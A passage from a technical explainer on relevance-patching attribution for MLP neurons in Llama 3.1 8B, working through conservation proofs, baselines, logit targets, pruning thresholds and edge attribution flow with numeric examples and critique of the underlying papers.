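| Total | | | 10.57 | 5.28 |

Without halving, the scores add up to twice the activation. The half rule gives half the activation, 2.64, to each branch. Only $x_1$ affects the gate branch, so $x_1$ gets all of that branch's half. It also accounts for two thirds of the up input, which adds 1.76 and brings its score to 4.40. The remaining 0.88 goes to $x_2$.

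The same happens for any input and any weights. Multiplying each gradient by its input and adding up the results gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = s\,\big[(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) + (u \cdot x)(g \cdot x)\big] = 2h.$$

Halving the gradient brings the sum back to $h$. Without this halving, a path through two gated blocks would count four times and a path through all 32 would count about 4.3 billion times, so the scores of early neurons would depend mostly on how many blocks lay above them.

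The other steps don't need halving because they are linear, meaning that each output is a sum of inputs times fixed numbers. For a linear function $f(x) = Bx$, multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives the output, $Bx$. Attention and RMSNorm are linear with their frozen factors. The down projection and the residual connection, which carries the stream forward unchanged, are also linear.

Conservation follows for the whole model. Let $r^{(i)}$ now stand for the residual stream after layer $i$ at all token positions, and let $J$ be the matrix of modified gradients from $r^{(i-1)}$ to $r^{(i)}$. The results for the separate steps combine to give $J r^{(i-1)} = r^{(i)}$. By the chain rule,

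$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial r^{(i-1)}} \cdot r^{(i-1)} = \frac{\partial T}{\partial r^{(i)}}\,J\,r^{(i-1)} = \frac{\partial T}{\partial r^{(i)}} \cdot r^{(i)}.$$

So the total score is the same at every layer. Each logit is linear in the final stream once the last RMSNorm's divisor is fixed, so the total there equals the target. The argument holds only if the blocks have no bias terms, because constants don't scale with the input. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that automates the interpretation of circuits, states this result for each output logit.

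The total refers to the residual stream after one layer, summed over positions and coordinates, not to all the MLP neurons in the model. Suppose neuron B contributes 5 to a logit, and neuron A in an earlier layer supplies all of B's input and has no other effect. Both neurons have a score of 5, although the logit is only 5. Both scores are correct because the whole contribution passes through both neurons. But together they add up to 200 per cent of the logit, so we can't treat neuron scores as separate parts that sum to the target.

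Conservation can also make a neuron's score understate the effect of ablating it. Suppose neuron A supplies a later neuron's entire gate input and neuron B supplies its entire up input. Setting either A or B to zero would remove the later neuron's whole activation, say 5.28, but the half rule gives each of them 2.64. Without halving, each would score 5.28, which matches the effect of ablating it separately. RelP therefore divides the credit for a joint effect, and may give a low rank to a neuron that is necessary but acts only in combination with others. Ablating a circuit as a whole can help show whether this harms the circuit.

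### A contrasting prompt or zero as the baseline

A score always compares the actual activation with some alternative. For the subject-verb agreement tasks, Arora and colleagues took the alternative from a paired prompt:

$$\mathrm{RelP}_k(x; x') = \big(h_k(x) - h_k(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial T_{\text{rep}}}{\partial h_k}.$$

The gradient comes from the original prompt $x$, and the contrasting prompt $x'$ supplies only the baseline activation. The two prompts need matching token positions so that a neuron's activation at "parents" can be compared with its activation at "parent".

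A paired baseline isolates the difference between the prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 whenever a verb is likely to come next, whether the subject is singular or plural. Its activation is the same on "The parents" and "The parent", so its paired score is zero. With a zero baseline, its score is 4 times the gradient, which is nonzero if the neuron raises one verb form more than the other.

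The two scores measure different things, so neither is more correct. If we paired the Dallas question with a question about Oakland, neurons that respond to any request for a capital would probably have similar activations on both and get scores near zero. Neurons for Texas would remain. That would help us study how the model distinguishes the two states, but would hide part of how it arrives at a capital. Arora and colleagues used a zero baseline for their state-capital circuits.

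They also argue that unpaired tracing is practical because real text doesn't come in templates, and for many behaviours researchers have no hypothesis from which to construct a contrasting prompt. A baseline of zero is always available, but it credits a neuron even for activity that stays the same on every input. It also doesn't match an evaluation that sets the excluded neurons to their means. Arora and colleagues evaluated their unpaired circuits with both zero and mean ablation, and MLP activations gave the smallest circuits either way.

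The conservation proof applies only to the zero baseline. In the worked example, changing the input to $x' = (1, 1)$ lowers the gate input to 1, the up input to 2 and the activation to 1.46, so the actual change in activation is 3.82. Only $x_1$ differs, by 1, and its halved gradient is 2.20, so paired RelP gives a score of 2.20 and leaves 1.62 of the change unexplained. The half rule makes the scores add up when the whole input goes to zero, but it can underestimate the effect of smaller changes. Paired scores may still rank neurons well, but they aren't exact shares of the difference between two prompts.

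### A logit difference or the top five logits as the target

For subject-verb agreement, the natural target is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, which determines their relative probability. Arora and colleagues kept this target even in their unpaired agreement experiments, so only the baseline was unpaired, and they still had to specify which wrong verb to compare with.

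An open question such as the one about Dallas has no single wrong answer to compare with the right one. Arora and colleagues instead used the sum of the five highest logits at the final position, which works as a target on any prompt.

The sum is open to an objection. Since probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, a neuron that raises every logit by 1 adds 5 to the target without making any answer more likely. Three invented neurons show how the two targets can rank the same effects differently:

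| Effect on the logits | Austin | Texas | The | Oklahoma | Dallas | Top-five sum | Austin minus Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every token | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 | 0 |
| Moves the choice from Texas to Austin | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Raises Austin only | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The sum gives the highest score to the neuron that affects every token equally, and a score of zero to the neuron that multiplies the probability of "Austin" relative to "Texas" by $e^4$, or about 55.

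The problem can also arise without an unusual neuron. Suppose we add the same vector $w$ to every row of the unembedding matrix. If $r$ is the normalised final vector, every logit changes by $w \cdot r$, so the model's probabilities stay the same on every prompt. But the sum of the top five logits changes by $5\,w \cdot r$, and the neurons' scores change with it. Two models that behave identically could therefore have different neurons at the top of the list. The change in the sum also matters if a neuron has to account for a certain share of it. A logit difference has neither problem, because the added terms cancel.

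Arora and colleagues say they follow Ameisen and colleagues in using the top logits, but the two procedures differ. Ameisen and colleagues give each candidate token its own node in the graph, with its own incoming connections, and weight each node by the token's probability when they prune the graph. If "Austin" has a probability of 96.5 per cent and "Dallas" 0.2 per cent, nearly all the weight goes to features that influence "Austin". In a plain sum of logits, adding a unit to the logit for "Dallas" counts as much as adding one to the logit for "Austin".

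Probability weights alone don't remove a constant shift. A feature that raises every logit equally still has a connection to the "Austin" node, and the pruning algorithm uses the absolute size of connections. We can remove the shift by measuring each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary. This target is still linear in the logits, so conservation still holds and no extra backward pass is needed. It would give the first neuron in the table a score of zero. But it wouldn't help with the neuron that moves the choice from Texas to Austin, because that neuron's effects on the five tokens cancel when added together.

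The log-probability of "Austin" also stays the same when a constant is added to every logit, but it saturates as the probability approaches 1. Its slope with respect to the "Austin" logit is one minus the probability, or only 0.035 at 96.5 per cent, so even neurons that strongly support the answer would have small scores.

A better option is to measure a neuron's effect on each candidate token separately. In ADAG, Arora and colleagues select neurons by the top-five sum, then compute each neuron's contribution to each of the top logits. A neuron that only shifts these logits together would make nearly equal contributions to them, while one that moves the choice between two answers would make contributions of opposite sign. Researchers can use these contributions to find unimportant neurons that passed the selection, but not to recover important ones that the sum excluded. They can also trace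 directly from a particular contrast between tokens. The open-source package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* accepts specific logits or directions as targets.

We don't know how much this objection matters in practice. In the ADAG paper's Dallas example, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. When Arora and colleagues set one group of neurons at a time to zero, the probability stayed between 94 and 99 per cent for 22 of the 25 groups they list. Many of the selected neurons may have little influence on the choice, but the result could also arise because other neurons compensate for the missing group or because a probability near 100 per cent is hard to change. A more direct test would be to trace the same prompts with a centred target or a logit difference and compare the selected neurons. The objection doesn't affect the agreement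 results, because they use a logit difference. Steering also partly guards against the problem, because a neuron that changes the model's answer when researchers scale its activation must do more than shift every logit equally.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention weights keeps the scores conserved, but removes one way a neuron can affect the prediction. An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. A neuron can alter the prediction by changing a query or a key, so that the head takes information from different positions. RelP leaves out this effect because no gradient passes through the queries and keys in the replacement model.

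Suppose a head at the end of the prompt can attend to two positions. At full weight, the value vector at the first would contribute 5 to the target, and the one at the second would contribute 1. A neuron raises the weight on the first position from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers the weight on the second from 0.5 to 0.1. The head's contribution rises from 3 to 4.6, so the neuron is responsible for an increase of 1.6. RelP assigns 4.5 to whatever produced the first value vector, 0.1 to whatever produced the second, and nothing to the neuron that changed the attention weights. The scores still add up to 4.6, so checking conservation would not reveal the omission.

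Activation patching would detect the neuron's effect because it recomputes the attention weights. Integrated gradients takes its slopes from the original model, so it would also detect the effect, but only approximately. RelP leaves this effect out so that the calculation takes less computation and is more stable. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's improvement over attribution patching was smaller for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They suggest that a closer analysis of the gradients in self-attention could help.

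Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention. They say their method therefore identifies which information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. They suspect this affected one of their examples, in which their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, "National" has very little influence on the answer. They hypothesise that the word contributes mainly by changing where the model attends, since the model has to detect that the prompt already includes the N.

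The Dallas circuit has the same gap. A trace can show that neurons at "Dallas" contributed to "Austin" through attention, but not why the heads at the end of the prompt attended to "Dallas" rather than another word, or which neurons made them do so. Some tools address this question for learned features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language models' internal features, has graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include learned attention features. For each attention feature, it lists the pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position, that contribute most to the attention between them. In the ADAG paper, Arora and colleagues mention this kind of analysis as a possible extension but say they haven't yet studied it for MLP neurons.

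## Pruning neurons by a threshold

RelP gives a score to every neuron at every token position, which means millions of scores for a question as short as the one about Dallas. To get from these to a circuit, Arora and colleagues keep a neuron on an input $x$ only if its score is at least a set share $\tau$ of the target:

$$V(x) = \{\,v : \mathrm{RelP}_v(x) \ge \tau\,T(x)\,\}.$$

Here $T(x)$ is the sum of the five highest logits and $\tau$ is 0.005, so a neuron must account for at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. They used the same settings for the state capitals and for further case studies on addition, antonyms in nine languages and guessing a user's gender. They don't explain why they chose 0.005.

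Suppose the target is 90. The cut-off is then 0.45, or 0.90 if we double $\tau$ to 0.01. For six invented scores, the rule gives:

| Score | Share of the target | τ = 0.005 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 3.44% | Kept | Kept |
| 1.06 | 1.18% | Kept | Kept |
| 0.46 | 0.51% | Kept | Dropped |
| 0.44 | 0.49% | Dropped | Dropped |
| 0.02 | 0.02% | Dropped | Dropped |
| −0.80 | −0.89% | Dropped | Dropped |

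The neurons with scores of 0.46 and 0.44 have almost the same effect, but at the 0.005 threshold only one of them enters the circuit. A slight change in the prompt could reverse which one enters, which matters when researchers average over many traces.

The rule applies to each token position separately, so a neuron that accounts for 0.3 per cent of the target at each of three positions doesn't appear in the circuit, even though it contributes 0.9 per cent in total.

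The cut-off also changes with the target. If the target were 100, the cut-off would be 0.50 and the neuron with a score of 0.46 would be pruned. This makes a relative threshold awkward for a target that can be close to zero or negative, such as a logit difference. One question in the ADAG paper has "Atlanta" as its answer, but the model tends to give "Georgia" a higher probability. In one run, where Arora and colleagues had set a minor group of neurons to zero, "Georgia" had a probability of 62.9 per cent and "Atlanta" 33.6 per cent, so the logit for "Atlanta" was 0.63 lower. If the target were that difference, −0.63, the cut-off would be −0.003, and every neuron with a score of exactly zero would pass. The top-five sum avoids this problem as long as it is well above zero.

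### Whether large negative scores count

The neuron with a score of −0.80 lowers the target by more than the neuron with a score of 0.46 raises it. The printed rule drops the −0.80 neuron because a negative score can't exceed a positive cut-off. If the rule compared absolute values, it would keep this neuron at a threshold of 0.005 and drop it at 0.01, where the cut-off is 0.90.

The paper does not make clear whether Arora and colleagues applied the threshold to absolute values. The printed formula has no absolute value, but their tables of circuit neurons include many with negative scores. In the antonym task, for example, L30/N13513+ has an average score of −1.62 per cent of the target on Arabic prompts and 0.00 per cent on prompts in other languages. Under the printed rule, this neuron could enter a circuit only by scoring at least 0.5 per cent at some token position. The negative average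 would then have to come from positions where its score was below the threshold. A simpler explanation is that they used absolute values.

Other evidence suggests the same but isn't conclusive. For the agreement tasks, they ranked neurons by absolute score when counting the top neurons in each layer. Their list of neurons from a 500-neuron agreement circuit also seems to be ordered by absolute score, since −0.036 appears between 0.036 and 0.033. They selected connections by magnitude too. But in all these cases they selected by rank rather than by a threshold. In the ADAG paper they write only that a neuron's attribution must "exceed" the threshold. Transluce, the research organisation behind both papers, lists a threshold of 0.005 and five logits in its code documentation, which fits either version.

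ADAG's circuits contain groups of neurons that suppress an answer. When Arora and colleagues set one such group to zero on the Dallas question, the probability of "Austin" rose from 96.5 to 98.4 per cent. This result is also inconclusive, because a neuron that lowers the logit for "Austin" still gets a positive score on the sum if it raises the other four logits by more in total.

Whether the threshold applies to signed or absolute values affects what a circuit can explain. Suppose the neurons that support an answer contribute 6 to a logit difference and the neurons that oppose it contribute −4, so the difference is 2. A circuit with only the supporting neurons would account for three times the actual difference and leave out why the model isn't more confident. Absolute values are therefore better for a full account of a prediction, and anyone who reproduces the traces needs to report which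 of the two they used.

### How the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent

The Dallas circuit has 257 neurons. If each accounts for at least 0.5 per cent of the target, their scores add up to at least 128.5 per cent. The total can exceed 100 per cent because the scores of neurons in different layers overlap.

Within a single layer they don't overlap, because no MLP neuron in a layer provides input to another neuron in the same layer. Let $s$ be the gradient of the target in the replacement model with respect to the residual stream after layer $i$. Conservation then gives

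$$T = s \cdot \big(r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)}\big) + \sum_k \mathrm{RelP}_k,$$

where both terms cover all token positions and the sum runs over the neurons of layer $i$. The first term is what reaches the rest of the model without passing through that layer's MLP block. The neurons' scores are separate parts of the remainder, so within one layer we can add them up.

The next layer divides the same target again, so an effect that passes through neurons in both layers counts twice. If the 257 neurons were spread evenly over 32 layers, each layer would have about eight. Eight neurons at the minimum of 0.5 per cent account for only 4 per cent of the target, so every neuron in the circuit could pass the threshold and the circuit could still miss most of each layer's contribution.

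Positive scores can also add up to more than the target when other scores are negative. For example, in one layer, the part that bypasses the MLP block might contribute 70 to a target of 90, while some neurons contribute 50 and others −30. The positive contributions then add up to 120, or 133 per cent of the target. If the rule uses absolute values, some of the 257 neurons may have negative scores, and their total could be well below 128.5 per cent. With 200 positive and 57 negative scores, all at the minimum size, the total would be 71.5 per cent.

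If no part of a layer has a negative score, at most $1/\tau$ neurons in that layer can pass the threshold $\tau$, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The limit is 200 neurons per layer for $\tau = 0.005$ and 100 for $\tau = 0.01$. It does not apply when some scores are negative.

The sum of the scores therefore doesn't measure how much of the prediction a circuit explains. Neither does the number of neurons, which depends on how many layers an effect passes through as well as on how many separate effects there are. For example, a chain of five neurons that pass on the same effect adds five neurons to the circuit, while a single neuron with the same effect on the logits adds only one.

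### Fixing the size or the share of influence instead

Thresholds are common in circuit tracing. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, keeps every SAE feature whose estimated effect is above a chosen value, according to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*. For the agreement tasks, Arora and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their average score over the training prompts and kept the top $k$. They varied $k$ to compare neurons with SAE features at the same circuit size.

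Ameisen and colleagues prune by influence on the logits, which includes a node's indirect effects through other nodes. With their default settings, the pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* implements this kind of pruning for transcoder features. By default, it keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80 per cent of the total influence, and uses a separate threshold of 98 per cent for the connections. It also limits the graph to 7,500 feature nodes.

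These rules behave differently on two invented prompts. On the concentrated prompt, ten neurons each have a score of 5 per cent of the target, and another 500 each have a score of 0.1 per cent. On the diffuse prompt, 400 neurons each have a score of 0.25 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, the scores on each prompt add up to 100 per cent, and the last row uses them in place of influence.

| Rule | Neurons kept, concentrated prompt | Neurons kept, diffuse prompt |
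|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 per cent each | 10 | 0 |
| Top 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 per cent of the total | 310 | 320 |

With a threshold, a neuron's presence in the circuit means the same thing on both prompts, but the size of the circuit varies and can fall to zero. An empty circuit does not mean that no neurons were responsible for the prediction.

A fixed size makes circuits easy to compare and limits the work of interpreting them. But on the concentrated prompt, the rule picks 90 neurons from 500 with equal scores, so most of that circuit is arbitrary. On the diffuse prompt, it keeps only a quarter of the total.

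Keeping a share of the total adapts to both prompts but includes hundreds of weak neurons. It also depends on every score in the total. If we added thousands of neurons with tiny scores, we would need a larger circuit to reach 80 per cent, whereas a threshold would keep the same neurons. Because one effect can pass through several nodes, 80 per cent of the total influence isn't the same as 80 per cent of the prediction.

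Researchers can also choose a target loss and search for the smallest circuit that reaches it, as Gao and colleagues did for a range of target losses. The circuit's size then measures how much of the model is needed to perform the task at that level. But the search requires running the model repeatedly, while a threshold requires only one comparison per score, so a threshold is much more practical for tracing thousands of prompts separately.

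### What a threshold misses

A threshold is applied to each neuron separately, so it can remove a large effect that many neurons share. Suppose 200 neurons in one layer each account for 0.4 per cent of the target. Since they are in the same layer, their shares add up to 80 per cent, but a threshold of 0.5 per cent removes them all. Lowering it to 0.4 per cent would keep them all. We can look for such cases by tracing the same prompt at several thresholds and checking whether the circuit suddenly grows as the threshold falls. Arora and colleagues varied circuit size in their agreement experiments, but used a single threshold for the state capitals.

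Lowering the threshold doesn't recover backup neurons. Suppose neuron A raises the logit for "Austin", and neuron B would do the same but activates only when A is inactive. On an ordinary run, B's activation is zero, so its score is zero whatever its gradient, and any positive threshold drops it. If we then ablate A, B raises the logit instead and the answer hardly changes, which would suggest that A was unimportant even though the trace suggested it was important. Both results would be correct, because A did produce the answer on the ordinary run, but the model could have produced it without A.

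Two neurons can also be redundant while both are active. If either is enough to saturate a later step, the gradient of each is close to zero, and so is a score based on it. RelP's frozen factors change some of these gradients. But a neuron still gets a score of zero if it affects the answer only by changing attention weights, or if its effects on the top five logits cancel out.

A low score can mean that a neuron has a weak effect, that it would matter only in other circumstances, or that RelP doesn't measure the way it acts. Lowering the threshold reveals only the neurons with weak effects. To find the others, researchers need a different target or experiments that ablate several neurons together.

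### The twelve neurons removed by hand

Besides applying the threshold, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand, each in a different layer, from L2/N4786 to L23/N306. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers concluded that because these neurons are always active, they don't seem to provide useful information about a particular task.

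Seven of the 12 neurons still appear in their results for the gender task, so we can see how large these neurons' scores are. In this task, a user describes their interests and the model fills in the gender field of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. The table gives each neuron's average share of the target on the non-binary prompts and on the male and female prompts. AUROC is the chance that a neuron scores higher on a random non-binary prompt than on a random prompt from the other two classes, so 0.5 means the score doesn't distinguish non-binary prompts from the rest.

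| Neuron | Non-binary prompts | Male and female prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9/N4255 | 9.72% | 13.50% | 0.012 |
| L6/N5866 | 9.61% | 13.28% | 0.015 |
| L11/N11321 | 9.41% | 12.41% | 0.047 |
| L7/N6673 | 7.74% | 10.31% | 0.005 |
| L5/N7012 | 7.68% | 11.40% | 0.018 |
| L10/N11570 | 6.24% | 10.73% | 0.014 |
| L2/N4786 | 2.94% | 3.68% | 0.140 |

These contributions are large. The highest score that Arora and colleagues list for the non-binary class is 10.00 per cent, for a neuron whose description refers to gender identity and pronouns, and L9/N4255 comes close. The method therefore discards some of the largest contributors it finds. We can't measure the loss by adding the seven scores, because each neuron is in a different layer. The scores total about 75 per cent on the male and female prompts, but much of that could be the same effect passing from one neuron to the next.

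The AUROC values are also evidence against the claim that these neurons are unrelated to the task. All seven are far below 0.5, so the neurons' scores are almost always lower on non-binary prompts. This doesn't show that the neurons respond to gender, because a score depends on the gradient and the target as well as the activation, and can vary between prompts even if the activation is constant. All seven averages are between 20 and 42 per cent lower on the non-binary prompts, which would fit a common cause in the later layers. We would need to compare the activations to find out whether the neurons respond to gender.

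There is more reason to remove the neurons when the aim is to explain what distinguishes one prompt from another. With a zero baseline, a neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 2.0, or 2.2 per cent of a target of 90, even if its activation is close to 5 on every prompt. It would appear in every circuit without helping to explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

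Using the neuron's average activation as the baseline would deal with this more systematically. If the average is 4.9, the score falls to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, far below the cut-off of 0.45. On a prompt where the activation rises to 7, the score would be (7 − 4.9) × 0.4 = 0.84, and the neuron would stay. Removal by hand excludes it in both cases. With a mean baseline, the scores at each layer would no longer add up to the target, but the method would work in any model without a list of exceptions. The existing list applies only to Llama 3.1 8B. The documented settings for Transluce's code turn on a blacklist, presumably for these neurons.

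The effect of removing always-active neurons also depends on how researchers test the circuit. If they set everything outside it to its average, an always-active neuron with a steady activation stays near its usual value, so leaving it out has little effect. If they set everything outside to zero, they remove a contribution that the rest of the model may depend on, and the circuit could fail even if it contains every neuron specific to the task.

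## Connections between the neurons that are kept

Each edge in the circuit estimates how much one neuron contributed to the activation of a later one. For the Dallas question, we need these edges to tell whether the neurons for Texas activated the ones for naming a capital, or whether both groups raised the logit for "Austin" separately. A list of the 257 neurons isn't enough to tell which happened.

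The 13.8 million neuron activations on a 30-token prompt form about 95 trillion pairs. Arora and colleagues therefore prune the neurons first and compute edges only between those they keep. The 257 neurons kept form 32,896 pairs. Some of these pairs can't have an edge, because a neuron can influence only neurons in later layers, at the same or later token positions.

### The edge score

An edge score has the same form as a neuron's own RelP score, but the target is the activation of the later neuron. For a source neuron $s$ and a later neuron $t$,

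$$\mathrm{RelP}_{s\to t} = h_s\,\frac{\partial h_t^{\text{rep}}}{\partial h_s},$$

where the gradient comes from the replacement model. If the source has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.5 to the later neuron's activation, the edge score is 1. If the later neuron has an activation of 4, the source supplies a quarter of it. The rest comes from other neurons and from the token embeddings. In the ADAG paper, Arora and colleagues also compute edges from the embeddings to the neurons and from the neurons to the logits, so a path can run all the way from "Dallas" to "Austin".

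The half rule can make edge scores, like neuron scores, understate how much the later neuron's activation would drop without the source neuron. In the earlier example, the rule credits the second input with 0.88 of the activation, but setting that input to zero would remove 1.76.

The transcoder features that Ameisen and colleagues trace don't have this problem, because each edge between them ends at the later feature's input, before its nonlinearity. That input is a plain sum of contributions once attention and normalisation are frozen.

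Edges also take more computation than neuron scores, because one backward pass from the target is enough to score every neuron, but the edges need a backward pass from each later neuron. Arora and colleagues at first ran these passes one at a time, which left much of the hardware idle, and then batched them for ADAG.

### Attribution flow

An edge score is measured in units of the later neuron's activation, so we can't use it to compare edges that lead to different neurons. Supplying 1 to a neuron that barely affects the answer matters less than supplying 0.2 to one that decides it. Arora and colleagues therefore convert each edge score into an attribution flow, which is the share of the later neuron's activation that the source supplies, multiplied by the later neuron's own score:

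$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathrm{RelP}_{s\to t}}{h_t}\,\mathrm{RelP}_t.$$

Dividing by the activation also prevents a confusion over signs, as three invented cases show:

| Later neuron's activation | Amount supplied | Share | Later neuron's score | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| −4 | −1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 1 | −0.25 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the later neuron has a negative activation but a positive score, because the target rises as the activation becomes more negative. The source makes the activation more negative, so it raises the target even though its edge score is −1. In the third row, the edge score is positive but the source lowers the target. The sign of the flow matches the source's effect on the target in all three rows.

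Since $\mathrm{RelP}_t$ is $h_t$ times the gradient of the target, the activation cancels:

$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s\to t} = h_s\,\frac{\partial h_t^{\text{rep}}}{\partial h_s}\,\frac{\partial T_{\text{rep}}}{\partial h_t}.$$

The flow is therefore the part of the source's effect on the target that passes through the later neuron.

Ameisen and colleagues also weigh edges by the importance of the later node when they prune, but they use absolute values. Suppose one source supplies 6 to a later node and another supplies −2, for a total of 4. Attribution flow divides each by the total, which gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5. With absolute values the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the pruning rule treats the −2 as if it were +2. Signed shares keep the difference in sign, but they can exceed 100 per cent and are harder to read as parts of a whole.

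Neither approach shows an edge whose only effect is to keep a neuron inactive. If one source supplies 5 and another −5, the later neuron's activation is zero, so the circuit omits that neuron and both edges. Ameisen and colleagues met this problem when they studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts. Features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, but their graphs include only active features. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". The edge formula for neurons uses a zero baseline, so finding suppressed neurons would require a similar comparison.

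### Direct and total effects

A source can affect a later neuron directly or by changing neurons in the layers between them. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 and supplies all of neuron B's activation of 3. Neuron C has an activation of 4, of which 3 comes from B and 1 comes directly from A. C's score is 2.0, and A and B affect the target only through C.

The total effect of A on C is 4, because everything in C comes from A by one route or the other. The direct effect is 1. To compute it, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at the MLP blocks between the two neurons, so that it passes only through the residual stream and the attention heads. The corresponding flows are:

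| Edge | Direct effect | Flow from direct effect | Total effect | Flow from total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A to C | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| B to C | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The direct flows into C add up to 2.0, which is C's score. The total effects add up to 3.5 because A's influence through B is counted on both the edge from A and the edge from B.

The direct flows out of a neuron also add up to its score. The flows from A are 1.5 to B and 0.5 to C, and A's score is 2.0. By the chain rule and conservation, the flows in and the flows out each add up to the score for every neuron in the replacement model, if we include the edges from the embeddings and to the logits. We can therefore check a pruned graph by adding up the edges into a neuron. If they total only 0.5 for a neuron with a score of 2.0, the graph leaves most of that score unexplained.

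The disadvantage of direct effects is that they miss influence that passes through neurons outside the graph. If pruning removes B, only the edge from A to C remains, with a flow of 0.5. With total effects, that edge would still have a flow of 2.0, although we couldn't see how the influence got there. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand, which may cause gaps of this kind, since some of those neurons have very high scores.

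Long chains make such gaps more likely. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use. Neurons in many layers may then perform the same function, and all of them appear in the graph. If one is missing, we may be unable to trace the chain further back.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues used direct effects for the edges. The neuron scores are still total effects on the target, because their gradients pass through all the later MLP blocks.

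### The edge experiment on verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used the subject-verb agreement tasks again to compare ways of scoring edges. They started with the top 1,000 neurons, computed the flow for each possible pair, and kept the edges with the largest absolute flows. They removed a neuron once it had lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing ones. They then measured faithfulness, which here is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average.

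The paper tests RelP with gradients stopped at the intermediate MLP blocks, RelP without these stops, and integrated gradients with ten steps. It calls the last method IG-inputs but gives the edge formula for IG-activations, so it is unclear which version was run.

RelP with stopped gradients beat both alternatives on faithfulness and completeness, reaching over 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. One plausible reason is that scoring edges by total effect wastes part of the edge budget, since a strong edge from A to C may mostly repeat a path through B that is already in the circuit.

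The advantage over integrated gradients is harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues don't mention stopping the gradients at intermediate MLP blocks for that method, so the comparison seems to change both the attribution method and where the gradients are stopped. Running integrated gradients with the same stops would show how much of the improvement comes from RelP.

The paper describes the 100,000 edges as 10 per cent of the candidates, but it also gives a maximum of 500,000 candidates per example, which would make the share at least 20 per cent. The maximum is right for 1,000 neurons, which form 499,500 pairs. The 10 per cent figure may come from dividing by the 1,000,000 cells of a 1,000-by-1,000 table, which would count each pair twice and also pair each neuron with itself. Or the circuit may have had only about 50,000 edges.

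It is also unclear what happened to the pruned edges during the test. The paper's formula for ablation replaces the activations of whole neurons. Suppose neuron A has edges to neurons B and C, and pruning removes only the edge to C. Testing that choice would mean giving C the average contribution from A while B still receives the actual one. If the test only ablated neurons that had lost all their edges, A would keep its actual activation and C would still receive A's full contribution. The 80 per cent would then be evidence that pruning kept the right neurons, but not that it kept the right edges.

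In an appendix, Arora and colleagues tested RelP on edges between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are larger components than single neurons. They used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better. In Llama 3.1, the best variant of RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as attribution patching, the simplest gradient method. IG-inputs averaged 0.10 and random selection averaged 0.74. RelP had the best score on three tasks, but tied with another method on two of them. The averages show no advantage for RelP over attribution patching on these edges, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method on the benchmark.

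### Reading a graph of 100,000 edges

If all 1,000 neurons remained in a circuit with 100,000 edges, each neuron would have an average of 100 incoming and 100 outgoing edges. Examining each edge for one second would take about 28 hours, and the circuit would cover only the choice between two verb forms. For comparison, the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a weight-sparse model has nine edges.

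Transcoder graphs are also too large to read directly. Ameisen and colleagues prune the number of edges by a factor of about 500, but tens of thousands often remain, which they call "too much information to interpret all at once". They use an interactive display to follow selected paths. In the ADAG paper, Arora and colleagues group the neurons automatically and draw only the 50 strongest edges for the Dallas question.

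A program can still use a graph of 100,000 edges. With one, a researcher can start at the logit for "Austin", list the strongest incoming edges and work backwards, or check whether any strong path runs from the Texas neurons to the ones for naming a capital. But the strongest path may be only a small part of the explanation. If 100 edges supply a neuron about equally, any one of them accounts for only about 1 per cent of its activation.

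The faithfulness result also doesn't apply to the simplified drawing, so we don't know how much of the preference for the right verb would remain with only 50 edges. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure this for their simplified diagrams, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

We can test individual edges more directly by ablating the source and measuring the change in the later unit. Ameisen and colleagues did this for every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, with attention held fixed. The influence of one feature on another, counting indirect paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The verb-agreement experiment measures only the final choice of verb, so it doesn't test whether ablating a particular neuron changes the later neurons as its edges predict. Testing a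 short path that someone wants to use as an explanation would take only a few extra runs of the model.

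## Testing whether a traced circuit carries the behaviour

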